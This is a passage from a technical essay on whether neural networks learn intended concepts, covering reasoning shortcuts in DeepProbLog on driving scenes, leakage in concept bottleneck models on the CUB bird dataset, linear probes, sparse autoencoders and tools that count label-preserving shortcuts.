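Concept annotations raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points but lowered its label score by three, so choosing between these models by label score would mean picking the one with worse concepts. When DeepProbLog was trained on labels alone, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.1 points for the label score but 6.2 for the concept score. As in the playing-card experiment, models with nearly the same label scores had learned different concepts.

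Marconato and colleagues also plotted confusion matrices, with one row for each true combination of concepts and one column for each predicted combination. A perfect model would fill only the diagonal. For some labels, the model trained without concept annotations predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene with that label. With annotations, the matrices were much closer to diagonal, except for left turns.

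Marconato and colleagues attribute this exception to the annotations, and the counts published by Xu and colleagues support this explanation. Annotators marked a left turn or a change to the left lane as possible more than 5,000 times, but they chose the three concepts that permit these moves only 1,404 times. For most of these clips, the annotated concepts and the rules therefore imply that the car can't go left, contradicting the label. There is no such shortage on the right, where annotators chose permitting concepts 12,264 times for about 6,500 possible turns and lane changes.

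Two papers give other signs of poor annotation. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the explanations "often vague or inaccurate" and shows a scene annotated with a green traffic light although no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing annotations, which left 11,300 images, about half the original number.

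The concept score of 39.4% should therefore be compared with the roughly 60% that full supervision achieves on the same annotations, not with 100%. The gap of about 21 points is still large, but it may include ordinary errors as well as reasoning shortcuts, since a shortcut by definition fits the labels perfectly and the label score is only 71%.

### Newer results on driving scenes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the label-only experiment for *Right for the Right Reasons* and got a concept F1 of 0.08, with a concept collapse of 0.82. They used the rsbench implementation of DeepProbLog, so the difference from 39.4% is weak evidence about the dataset. Their best method, which used 126 annotated images, reduced the collapse to 0.35 but raised the F1 only to 0.16.

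They also gave an ordinary DeepProbLog model those annotated images, along with increasing numbers of images that had only labels. Its concept score fell as they added label-only images, because the annotations had less influence on the concepts and the model could improve its total score by fitting the labels with other concepts.

Noisy annotations can't fully explain poor concepts in driving scenes. Bortolotti and colleagues' rsbench includes synthetic driving scenes with the same concepts as BDD-OIA but with exact concept labels, because a program sets the concepts before rendering each image. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a vision-language model (a network pretrained on images and text) had 0% concept accuracy on these scenes before further training. Training on the exact concept labels raised it to 37% on ordinary test scenes and 32% on scenes unlike the training data.

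Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use a smaller, audited version of the real dataset, with six concepts and a fixed rule that determines a single stop-or-go decision from them. They train on labels only but add traffic knowledge as a soft preference. For example, a light should not be red and green at once, so they give that combination a lower weight instead of forbidding it. They report that such knowledge helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the labels leave open.

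Their mathematics also shows a limit of the method. The training objective compares the weighted probability of the concept combinations that imply the correct label with the weighted probability of all combinations. If the model is already certain of one wrong combination that implies the correct label, the two quantities are equal whatever weight that combination has. The preference can therefore steer the model away from a shortcut only while the model is still undecided.

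### The bird dataset's species-level concepts

Concept annotations helped on the driving scenes, but they can produce misleadingly high scores. The standard dataset for concept bottleneck models, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 attributes were present and rated their own certainty. Koh and colleagues reduced the attributes to 112 concepts and replaced the individual annotations with a majority vote within each species.

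After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same 112 concept labels, and no two species share the same set. A network can therefore recognise the species from the bird's general appearance and infer the concepts from the species, whereas a bottleneck model is meant to predict the concepts first and use them to identify the species. The network would score 100% on concepts, even on the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch.

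Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the original image-level ones for the same 112 concepts. The two disagreed on about 18% of image-concept pairs. Among the 55% of pairs for which the worker labeling the image was completely certain, the figure was still about 16%, so workers' uncertainty isn't the main cause. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species-level label marks as absent, for example because only a minority of the species has that plumage. In the rest, the species-level label marks an attribute as present that the worker didn't see in the photograph.

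A model that matched the workers' annotations exactly would thus score 82% against the species-level labels. Bottleneck models score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must be predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. That probably explains much of the gap, but a model could score above 82% by predicting only what is visible. A majority vote corrects some of the mistakes individual workers make, and a model that identified the visible features accurately would agree with the vote in those cases.

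They then trained three kinds of model on one kind of label and tested them on the other. The first was an ordinary bottleneck model. The second was a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by a vector of numbers as well as a score. The third was restricted to computing each concept score from one small patch of the image. The table gives concept accuracy in percent.

| Trained on, tested on | Bottleneck model | Concept embedding model | Restricted model |
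|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels, species labels | 94.6 | 94.9 | 90.4 |
| Species labels, image labels | 81.1 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Image labels, image labels | 80.0 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Image labels, species labels | 84.1 | 84.1 | 77.7 |

Saralajew and colleagues take the cross-tests as evidence that the two sets of labels are "substantially consistent". But the scores don't show that the models detect the attributes in the images, because a table listing each species' typical concepts would score 82% on the image-level labels, slightly more than any of the trained models.

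Panousis and Marcos (2026) point out in *Clarity* that accuracy also overstates how well a model detects concepts when most of them are absent. If 20 of the 112 concepts are present, a model that never detects anything is correct on 82% of them. The audit also used AUC, which avoids this problem by measuring how well a model ranks present concepts above absent ones. Guessing scores 50%. When trained and tested on image-level labels, the bottleneck model had an AUC of 64% and the concept embedding model 67%, which is much less impressive than an accuracy of 80%.

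Panousis and Marcos propose measuring *precision*, the share of the concepts a model uses for an image that are actually present in it, and reporting it with label accuracy and the number of concepts used. Across several kinds of bottleneck model, they found that higher label accuracy often came with lower precision.

### How a concept score can encode the species

Concept scores can leak information about the label even when concept accuracy is perfect. Suppose there are four equally common species and one concept, "black wings". Species A and B have black wings, and C and D don't.

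| Species | True concept | Model's score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The true concept narrows the choice to two species, so guesses based on it alone would be right at most half the time. Every score in the table rounds to the correct value, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the four scores differ, so a score contains two bits of information about the species instead of the true concept's one. The inference layer can therefore learn which score belongs to which species and get every label right.

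This fits the definition of *task leakage* in Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026): the model's version of a concept, Ĉ, has more mutual information with the label Y than the true concept C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

Joint training rewards these scores. If the model gave honest scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, its concept loss would be zero, but its label loss would be at least −log 0.5 = 0.69, because it would have to guess between two species. With the scores in the table, the label loss can fall almost to zero, and the average concept loss is

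−(log 0.95 + log 0.75 + log 0.70 + log 0.95)/4 = 0.19.

The leaking model therefore has a lower total loss, even if training counts the concept loss three times. It could still leak with scores of 0.99, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01, which would reduce the concept loss to 0.06.

Suppose a person looks at a photograph of species B, sees that the wings are black, and corrects the score from 0.75 to 1. The inference layer has learned that very high scores mean species A, so this accurate correction changes its answer from right to wrong.

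One remedy is to round the scores before the inference layer uses them, as in the "hard" bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This works in the example but not for CUB with species-level labels, because the 112 rounded values together identify the species.

### Measurements of leakage

Two 2021 papers raised the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft concept scores can carry information about the label that hard ones can't. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues found that jointly trained bottleneck models encode more information about the label than their concepts do.

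Saralajew and colleagues measured leakage on CUB with *probes*, simple linear classifiers that predict the species from a trained model's concept scores alone. If the full model is much more accurate than the probe, it must be using something besides the scores. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

| Model | Concept labels | Full model | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
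| Concept embedding model | image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Bottleneck model | image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding model | species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Bottleneck model | species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |

The concept embedding model's inference layer uses the vectors rather than the scores, and a probe on those vectors recovers nearly all of the missing accuracy. A user who inspects only the scores would miss part of what the model relies on. The two lower rows also show that rounding doesn't help with species-level labels, since it lowers the probes' accuracy by less than one point.

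Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the workers' image-level annotations to find out how much accuracy the concepts could justify. The best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time. They treat this as a rough reference point, because the annotations contain mistakes and a photograph shows shades and shapes that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. Even so, 37.5% is far below the full models' accuracy.

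To find the source of the extra accuracy, they then trained models on only the species-level concepts and varied how much of the image each feature could cover. They again used a probe to measure how much information the scores contained about the species.

| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
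| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Most of the extra information thus seems to come from outside the small patch where a person would look for the attribute. However, the experiment doesn't isolate a single cause, because very small patches also make real attributes hard to recognise and the networks differ in more than patch size.

When the researchers added the label loss to the 33-pixel model, the species accuracy recoverable from its scores rose from 42.8% to 55.0%. Its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, even though the model had annotations for every concept.

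*Measuring What Matters* (2026) covers more designs and reports leakage, the extra information that predicted concepts contain about the label. A concept embedding model scored 0.098, almost twice the 0.052 of an ordinary bottleneck model, although each figure comes from a single training run. An energy-based model scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts.

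*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test for leakage. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the images, and retrain the model. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy at predicting classes should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's model passed. A "label-free" bottleneck model, which gets its concepts from a pretrained network instead of annotators, leaked strongly.

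### Tests of whether a score depends on the right part

A score for wing colour should depend on the wing, but Margeloiu and colleagues had already published heat maps in which scores for wing pattern and leg colour responded to the whole bird. Later researchers measured this effect, and Saralajew and colleagues summarise their results. Huang and colleagues (2024) checked whether each concept's heat map peaked near the body part it names, and most concepts in standard bottleneck models failed this test with each of the eight networks they tried. Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, found that covering either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the bird changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points. Jeon and colleagues (2025) deleted the relevant region when testing label-free models, and the concept scores kept 87–90% of their value.

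Heat maps are only approximate, but each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could measure exactly how often that patch was close to the right body part. They counted only concepts that were present and that the model had detected.

| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
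| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model often used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. This works because the head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines every concept label. Image-level labels reduced this bias because they differ between birds of the same species. Even with image-level labels, the model passed a stricter test only 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test checked whether the patch lay closer to the named part than to another part with the same kind of attribute.

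In a second experiment, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept names. The 33-pixel model's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.44 on average, compared with about 0.08 when they blurred a random area. The concept embedding model's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.03, about 0.02 more than for a random area. Yet the blurring changed this model's species prediction in 19% of cases, so the model had used the blurred part to name the species even though its concept scores barely changed.

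### What corrections by hand can show

Concept supervision works, at least in part. It raised DeepProbLog's concept score on driving scenes from 39.4% to 60.5%, and image-level labels made the bird model focus on more relevant parts of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga defends concept models further, arguing that some leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete, because the listed concepts alone can't determine the label. Saralajew and colleagues accept this for CUB and object only to crediting the concepts with accuracy that comes from elsewhere.

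The defenders also argue that correcting concepts by hand often improves the labels. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, describe this correction in a concept embedding model. The model learns two vectors for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and passes on the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻, where p is its probability that the concept is present. A person who sees the concept in the image replaces the mixture with v⁺. Hill and colleagues extend this to narrower concepts, so a user can correct "contains onions" as well as "contains vegetables", and they report that corrections at both levels raise label accuracy.

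Such models can also be trained with corrected concept values. In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues replaced a quarter of the concept embedding model's concept predictions with the true values during training. The inference layer therefore learns to use corrections, which makes failures like the one with species B less likely.

A successful correction shows that the inference layer responds sensibly to the right value, but not that the extractor would have found that value in the right part of the image, because the correction replaces the extractor's output. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this kind of replacement to test for leakage. If a model's label accuracy drops when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones, the predicted concepts must have contained other information.

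On CUB, the result also depends on where the corrections come from. If they come from the species-level labels, correcting all 112 concepts gives the model enough information to identify the species, so label accuracy can rise even if the extractor has learned nothing about wings or legs. A person looking at the photograph would give corrections closer to the image-level annotations. The best classifier trained on those reached 37.5% accuracy, while the uncorrected models in the audit reached between 58% and 77%. Correcting every concept to match what is visible could therefore make the species predictions worse. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test this, and an expert birdwatcher might provide better values than the online workers who annotated the images.

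## Probing ordinary classifiers for attributes they were not taught

An ordinary image classifier has no concept layer. It turns pixels into a label through many layers of *units*, whose outputs are numbers called *activations*, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. Yet researchers have often found attributes such as stripes or wheels when they searched trained networks for them. This is the strongest evidence that a network can learn human concepts from labels alone.

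One way to search for an attribute is to train a *linear probe* on a network's activations, using images labeled for that attribute. If a is the list of activations for an image, the probe predicts that the attribute is present when w·a + t is above zero. Training adjusts only w and t, not the network. Researchers keep the probe simple because, as *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) points out, the best unrestricted probe would work directly from the raw image.

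The other way is *unit-level matching*, which requires no further training. It compares where a unit is active with where people have marked an attribute.

### Detectors in label-trained networks

In an early success in 2015, Escorcia and colleagues found "attribute centric nodes" for properties such as furry and wooden in a network trained only to recognise objects, as *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) recounts. When they disabled the nodes for a set of attributes, the network became worse at recognising objects with those attributes.

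Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, searched more systematically. They combined several image collections with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they selected the locations with the top 0.5% of its activations and compared this area with the area of each concept:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one).

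A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since only about 8% of the unit's area has to lie on the concept if the unit and the concept cover equally large areas. It is still far above chance, which would give an IoU of about 0.0025 for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels.

Human raters checked the automatic labels for units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to classify 205 kinds of places. For 194 of the layer's 256 units, the raters agreed with descriptions that people had written in an earlier study. Among these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones.

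The detectors also depended on the training task. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than those trained to recognise single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the objects in it. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. If they are right, labels that depend on a concept should encourage a network to learn it.

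However, the method matched only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection to any unit, according to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). The rest could be absent from the network or spread over several units.

### Decoding, direction and use

The statement that a network "has learned wheels" can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
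|---|---|---|
| The attribute can be decoded | Train a probe, and train it again on random labels | The probe does as well on the random labels |
| The attribute has its own direction or unit | Change only this attribute in an image, or only the others | The unit ignores the attribute or responds to the others |
| The network uses the attribute for the label | Remove or replace the activations that carry it | The label stays the same |

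### Decodable attributes and control tasks

Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard bird classifier and found them less accurate than the concept outputs of a bottleneck model. They consider high probe accuracy necessary but not sufficient for explaining a network through concepts.

A probe may also do well because it learns the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in language models. In a *control task*, every distinct word gets a random tag, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict the tags. The network can't have learned random tags, so any success must come from the probe. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar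 accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind this measure. Its probe reached 74% accuracy on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it best. A probe that learned the random tags entirely by itself should do so from any activations, so comparing with an untrained network is a useful second check.

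Probing the bird photographs requires controls because a linear probe can recover even an attribute that corresponds to nothing visible. Suppose someone labels each of the 200 species in CUB "heads" or "tails" by tossing a coin. If a classifier's last layer has 512 activations and each species forms a tight cluster there, a linear probe can separate the two groups almost perfectly, because a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can divide 200 clusters in general position into any two groups. Decoding "black wings" from such a layer with species-level labels therefore shows little more than that the network can tell species apart.

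*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) has a related problem. The researchers extracted components, without using attribute labels, from a network trained on CUB labels to 77% accuracy. They averaged each component over all images of a species before matching it to the 312 attributes. A match between species averages can't show whether a component follows the attribute or the species. Distinguishing the two would require comparing birds of the same species that differ in the attribute.

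A failed linear probe is not conclusive either. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (0, 0) for red squares, (1, 1) for red circles, (1, 0) for blue squares and (0, 1) for blue circles. A straight line can separate the red squares from everything else, but none can separate red from blue, so a linear probe would detect "red square" and miss "red", even though the two activations together determine the colour.

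### Attributes with a direction or unit of their own

The vector w of a successful probe is a direction in activation space. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) builds a concept layer from such directions. To find a direction for "stripes", for example, it fits a linear boundary between the activations of striped and unstriped examples and takes the vector perpendicular to that boundary. Any probe produces a direction, though, so the direction means little unless it responds only to stripes.

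Having a dedicated unit is a stricter condition, and Bau and colleagues tested whether it arises by chance. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of the AlexNet layer. As in the earlier example with brightness and size, a rotation need not change any label or make a linear readout less accurate. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the trained units were much easier to interpret than a random rotation of them.

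In the same experiment, the rotated network classified equally well, so good labels don't require such an arrangement. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, also reduced the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

Most recent work looks for directions instead of units, using sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind rewrites the activations a as a list of features z and then reconstructs them:

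z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c) and â = Dz + b.

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most features at or near zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training needs no attribute labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with human-annotated attributes in CLIP and DINOv2, two networks trained without class labels. For each bird attribute, they chose up to three features that together best matched the annotations. All four types of autoencoder did much worse than linear probes, so the activations contained attribute information that the features did not isolate.

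They also edited bird photographs to change one attribute at a time, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. This edit should switch on the features for "spotted" and switch off those for "solid". With one type of autoencoder, longer feature lists matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. Some of the matched features probably tracked properties that tend to occur with the attribute.

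Naming a feature from the images that activate it most is also unreliable. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave a multimodal language model an explanation of a feature and asked which of two new images activated the feature more. For bird features from DINOv3, another network trained without labels, the model was right 59% of the time with a text description, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 64% with the most activating images, 70% with weakly activating images added, and 71% with reconstructed images that showed what changed when the researchers turned the feature up or down.

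### Whether the network uses the attribute

Information can remain in a network after the last computation that needed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this "leftover" information and notes that a probe can't distinguish it from information the network relies on. To tell the two apart, researchers have to intervene. They can remove activations (*ablation*) or replace them with activations from another input (*patching*).

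*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies both probing and patching to vision transformers that count objects, and finds that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which activations affect the prediction. These networks keep a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens, but patching these tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching changed the predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

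*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split in language models. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Network dissection didn't include such a test, so it can't show what role its detectors played. The ablations by Escorcia and colleagues did test whether the network used its units, but they can't separate the effects of two concepts that share a unit. If a "furry" unit also responds to brown, disabling it will make a network worse at recognising bears whether fur or colour was the clue. Similarly, Koh and colleagues point out that even if a probe predicts a concept well from a combination of units, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only this concept changes.

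*SALVE* (2025) takes an image classifier trained with labels, fits a sparse autoencoder to its last layer before the label, checks the features with visualisations and uses them to edit the classifier's weights. It ranks features for each class by their average activation over all images of that class, which favours features that stand for the entire class. For example, a "church" feature may control the label "church" very well without showing that the network has learned "steeple".

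### From a trained classifier to a bottleneck model

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, built bottleneck models from the features of label-trained classifiers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a classifier's activations. For each feature, they showed the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activated it strongly and ten that didn't, and asked for a name. GPT-4.1 then marked whether the named concept was present in up to 1,000 images. Finally, they trained a concept layer on these annotations and a sparse linear layer to compute the label from the concepts.

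The table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers tuned the bottleneck models so that five concepts, on average, accounted for 95% of the contributions to a class's score. The comparison models used concepts chosen without looking inside the classifier.

| Dataset | Concepts found | Original classifier | New bottleneck model | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (CUB) | 278 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 69.1 |
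| 7 types of skin lesion | 73 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 64.6 |
| 1,000 general categories (ImageNet) | 2,648 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

The new models lost only three to seven points, which suggests that label-trained classifiers contain nameable properties that are nearly sufficient for their tasks. Their concepts were also easier to predict than those of the comparison models. On CUB, the new concept layer reached an AUC of 90% on GPT-4.1's annotations of test images, while the best comparison model reached 62% on annotations of its own concepts.

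But GPT-4.1 supplied the names and annotations, so the classifier's labels weren't the only supervision. De Santis and colleagues also tried replacing the concepts with random words. The real concepts gave higher accuracy only when each decision depended on very few of them. With ten or more, random words gave about the same accuracy, which the researchers attribute to leakage.

The results don't show that the original classifiers used these concepts either. In one example, the new model misdiagnosed a skin lesion partly because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting this concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. But this intervention was on the new model, which has to compute its label from the named concepts. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a concept layer detects the intended property or something correlated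 with it.

### Equal outputs with different internal structure

These tests are needed because a network can produce good outputs without having good internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. There are so few inputs that another picture can show everything a hidden unit does.

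Kumar and colleagues studied a network that draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They then took a second network with the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two outputs look identical, but left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network and persists. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output.

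Changing some single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, while changing any single weight in the trained network distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure *fractured*, because the network computes one regularity in several unconnected places, and *entangled*, because unrelated properties change together.

The disorder in the trained network remained when Kumar and colleagues tried another set of axes and moved the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the network's units are only a rotated version of an orderly set, as in the AlexNet experiment. The evidence is still narrow, because they studied a few pictures, each with its own network, and judged the order inside largely by eye. They also leave open whether a network trained on many skulls would learn the symmetry. For large models they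 rely on scattered failures. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks, an error that GPT-4 no longer made.

Gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network alongside a second that learned to compress its hidden activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. With this reward, a network that drew a butterfly had more regular hidden units and almost the same output. On division modulo 97, the method cut the training needed to solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12. This suggests that internal structure can affect how quickly a network generalises, even when its training accuracy is perfect.

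If two classifiers give exactly the same probabilities, their last-layer representations are the same up to a linear map, provided that their activations and label vectors vary in every direction. Linear probes then work equally well on both. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this can fail completely when the probabilities are only almost the same.

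The construction rearranges the label vectors and moves each image's activations along with its label. As the label vectors get longer, both classifiers become nearly certain of the same label. They still disagree about which wrong label is second most likely, but this hardly affects the probabilities. In a simulation, the divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001.

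Two networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs also arranged the classes differently, though their test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in the other. However, these networks had to compress each image to two numbers, and the probabilities they gave the classes were not close. In a simple synthetic task, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large networks may differ less.

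Later papers study conditions that rule out such differences. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) examines which measures of closeness between outputs guarantee similar representations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends approximate guarantees to earlier layers, but under a condition difficult to test. Until such conditions are easier to check, a probe result from one training run may not hold for another run with the same accuracy.

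### Why a successful probe is compatible with a shortcut

A probe learns from attribute labels, which the models in the shortcut theorems never receive. For example, the swapped driving model exchanges the names "pedestrian" and "red light". If the four scenes are equally common, its "pedestrian" output is right only half the time. A linear probe for pedestrians, trained on these two outputs with annotated images, would put all its weight on the "red light" output and be right every time. The annotations show which output corresponds to pedestrians, and the stop-or-go labels don't contain that information.

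The merged model gives the same outputs for a pedestrian as for a red light, so the best probe on those outputs would reach only 75% accuracy. A probe on an earlier layer could still succeed. Pedestrians and red lights look different, and the network has to detect both to stop, so it may well represent them separately until the layer that merges them. The attribute would then be decodable from the network, but the output named "pedestrian" would still be wrong, and the ambulance rule receives only that output. Engineers could replace the output with the probe, but they would then be using concept supervision.

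## Detecting wrong concepts without concept labels

Fitting a probe requires images annotated for the attribute, which engineers who train on labels alone usually don't have. High label accuracy doesn't rule out wrong concepts either, because a model with a reasoning shortcut gets the labels right. But the engineers have the rule and can train as many models as they like.

### Counting shortcuts with logic software

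The formula that counts deterministic shortcuts doesn't involve a trained model, so engineers can evaluate it before training one. But three yes-or-no concepts allow about 17 million remappings, and four allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. Bortolotti and colleagues use countrss, the counting program in the rsbench suite, to turn the count into a problem for existing logic software.

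The program represents a remapping as a grid of zeros and ones. In the driving example, the grid has a row for each true value (red light, no red light, pedestrian, no pedestrian) and a column for each value the model can assign. A 1 means the model turns the row's value into the column's value. Countrss then writes a logical formula with one variable per grid entry. The formula requires that every true value become exactly one learned value, and that the rule still give the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training data. The swapped model's grid satisfies the formula. A grid that turns "pedestrian" into "no pedestrian" fails because the car would drive on when the road was clear except for a pedestrian.

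Each solution of the formula is one label-preserving remapping, so a count above one means the task has shortcuts. Counting these solutions is a standard problem. For large tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter, whose estimate is within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability.

The program assumes, as usual, that an image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It also assumes that each output depends on only one true concept, which keeps the grid small. For the 21 driving concepts, the grid has 42 × 42 = 1,764 entries, while a table that maps each of the two million concept vectors to an output would need about 44 million. The published counts for three bits fit this assumption. The outputs can correspond to the bits in six orders, and each output can keep its bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, which makes 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates.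 A single training example of parity excludes half of them, leaving the reported 192.

The count includes only readings that satisfy the same assumption. In the driving example, these are the correct and swapped readings, so the count is two, compared with 27 for an unrestricted extractor. The merged model is excluded because its "red light" output responds to both objects. Engineers can therefore rely on a count of one only if their network processes each concept separately.

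They also have to know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data. The generator of a synthetic task supplies these combinations, but someone with unannotated photographs has to guess them. Bortolotti and colleagues list the real driving dataset as the one rsbench task that countrss can't handle.

### Certifying that a task has no shortcuts

Takemura and colleagues ask only whether a second reading exists. Their procedure checks that the intended reading satisfies the constraints, forbids it, and searches for another solution. If there is none, the intended reading is unique. Otherwise, the procedure returns the second reading, so engineers can see which symbols a model might confuse. This check is hard in the worst case, but it took about half a second on each of the eight rsbench domains. The table shows how many shortcuts the search found in seven of them, up to a limit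 of 10,000.

| Task | Any reading | One-to-one readings only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of the digits 0 to 4, four training sums | 2 | 0 |
| Even–odd sums | 35 | 1 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 0 |
| Patterns of shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Two matching objects | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Real driving scenes | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The procedure's guarantee covers only one-to-one readings, so the procedure would certify the sums of the digits 0 to 4 despite the two shortcuts that merge digits. The software can also search for readings of any kind, so the first column is safer to rely on.

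For the shapes and driving scenes, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples per task. Adding examples can remove readings but never create them, so a count of zero would also hold for a full training set, but a large count shows only that those few examples don't determine the concepts.

### Comparing several trained models

To check whether a particular network has learned a shortcut, which a count of possible shortcuts can't show, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models to high label accuracy and comparing their concepts. This requires no concept annotations. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the labels perfectly must assign the same concepts, so when two such models assign different concepts to an image, at least one of them has learned a shortcut.

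van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 models on the XOR of two handwritten bits. All 20 learned to predict the labels. Nine read the bits correctly and 11 flipped both. If someone had trained just two of these models, the two would have agreed with a probability of 48%, and in most of those cases both would have been wrong. For five models, the probability of complete agreement falls to about 4%.

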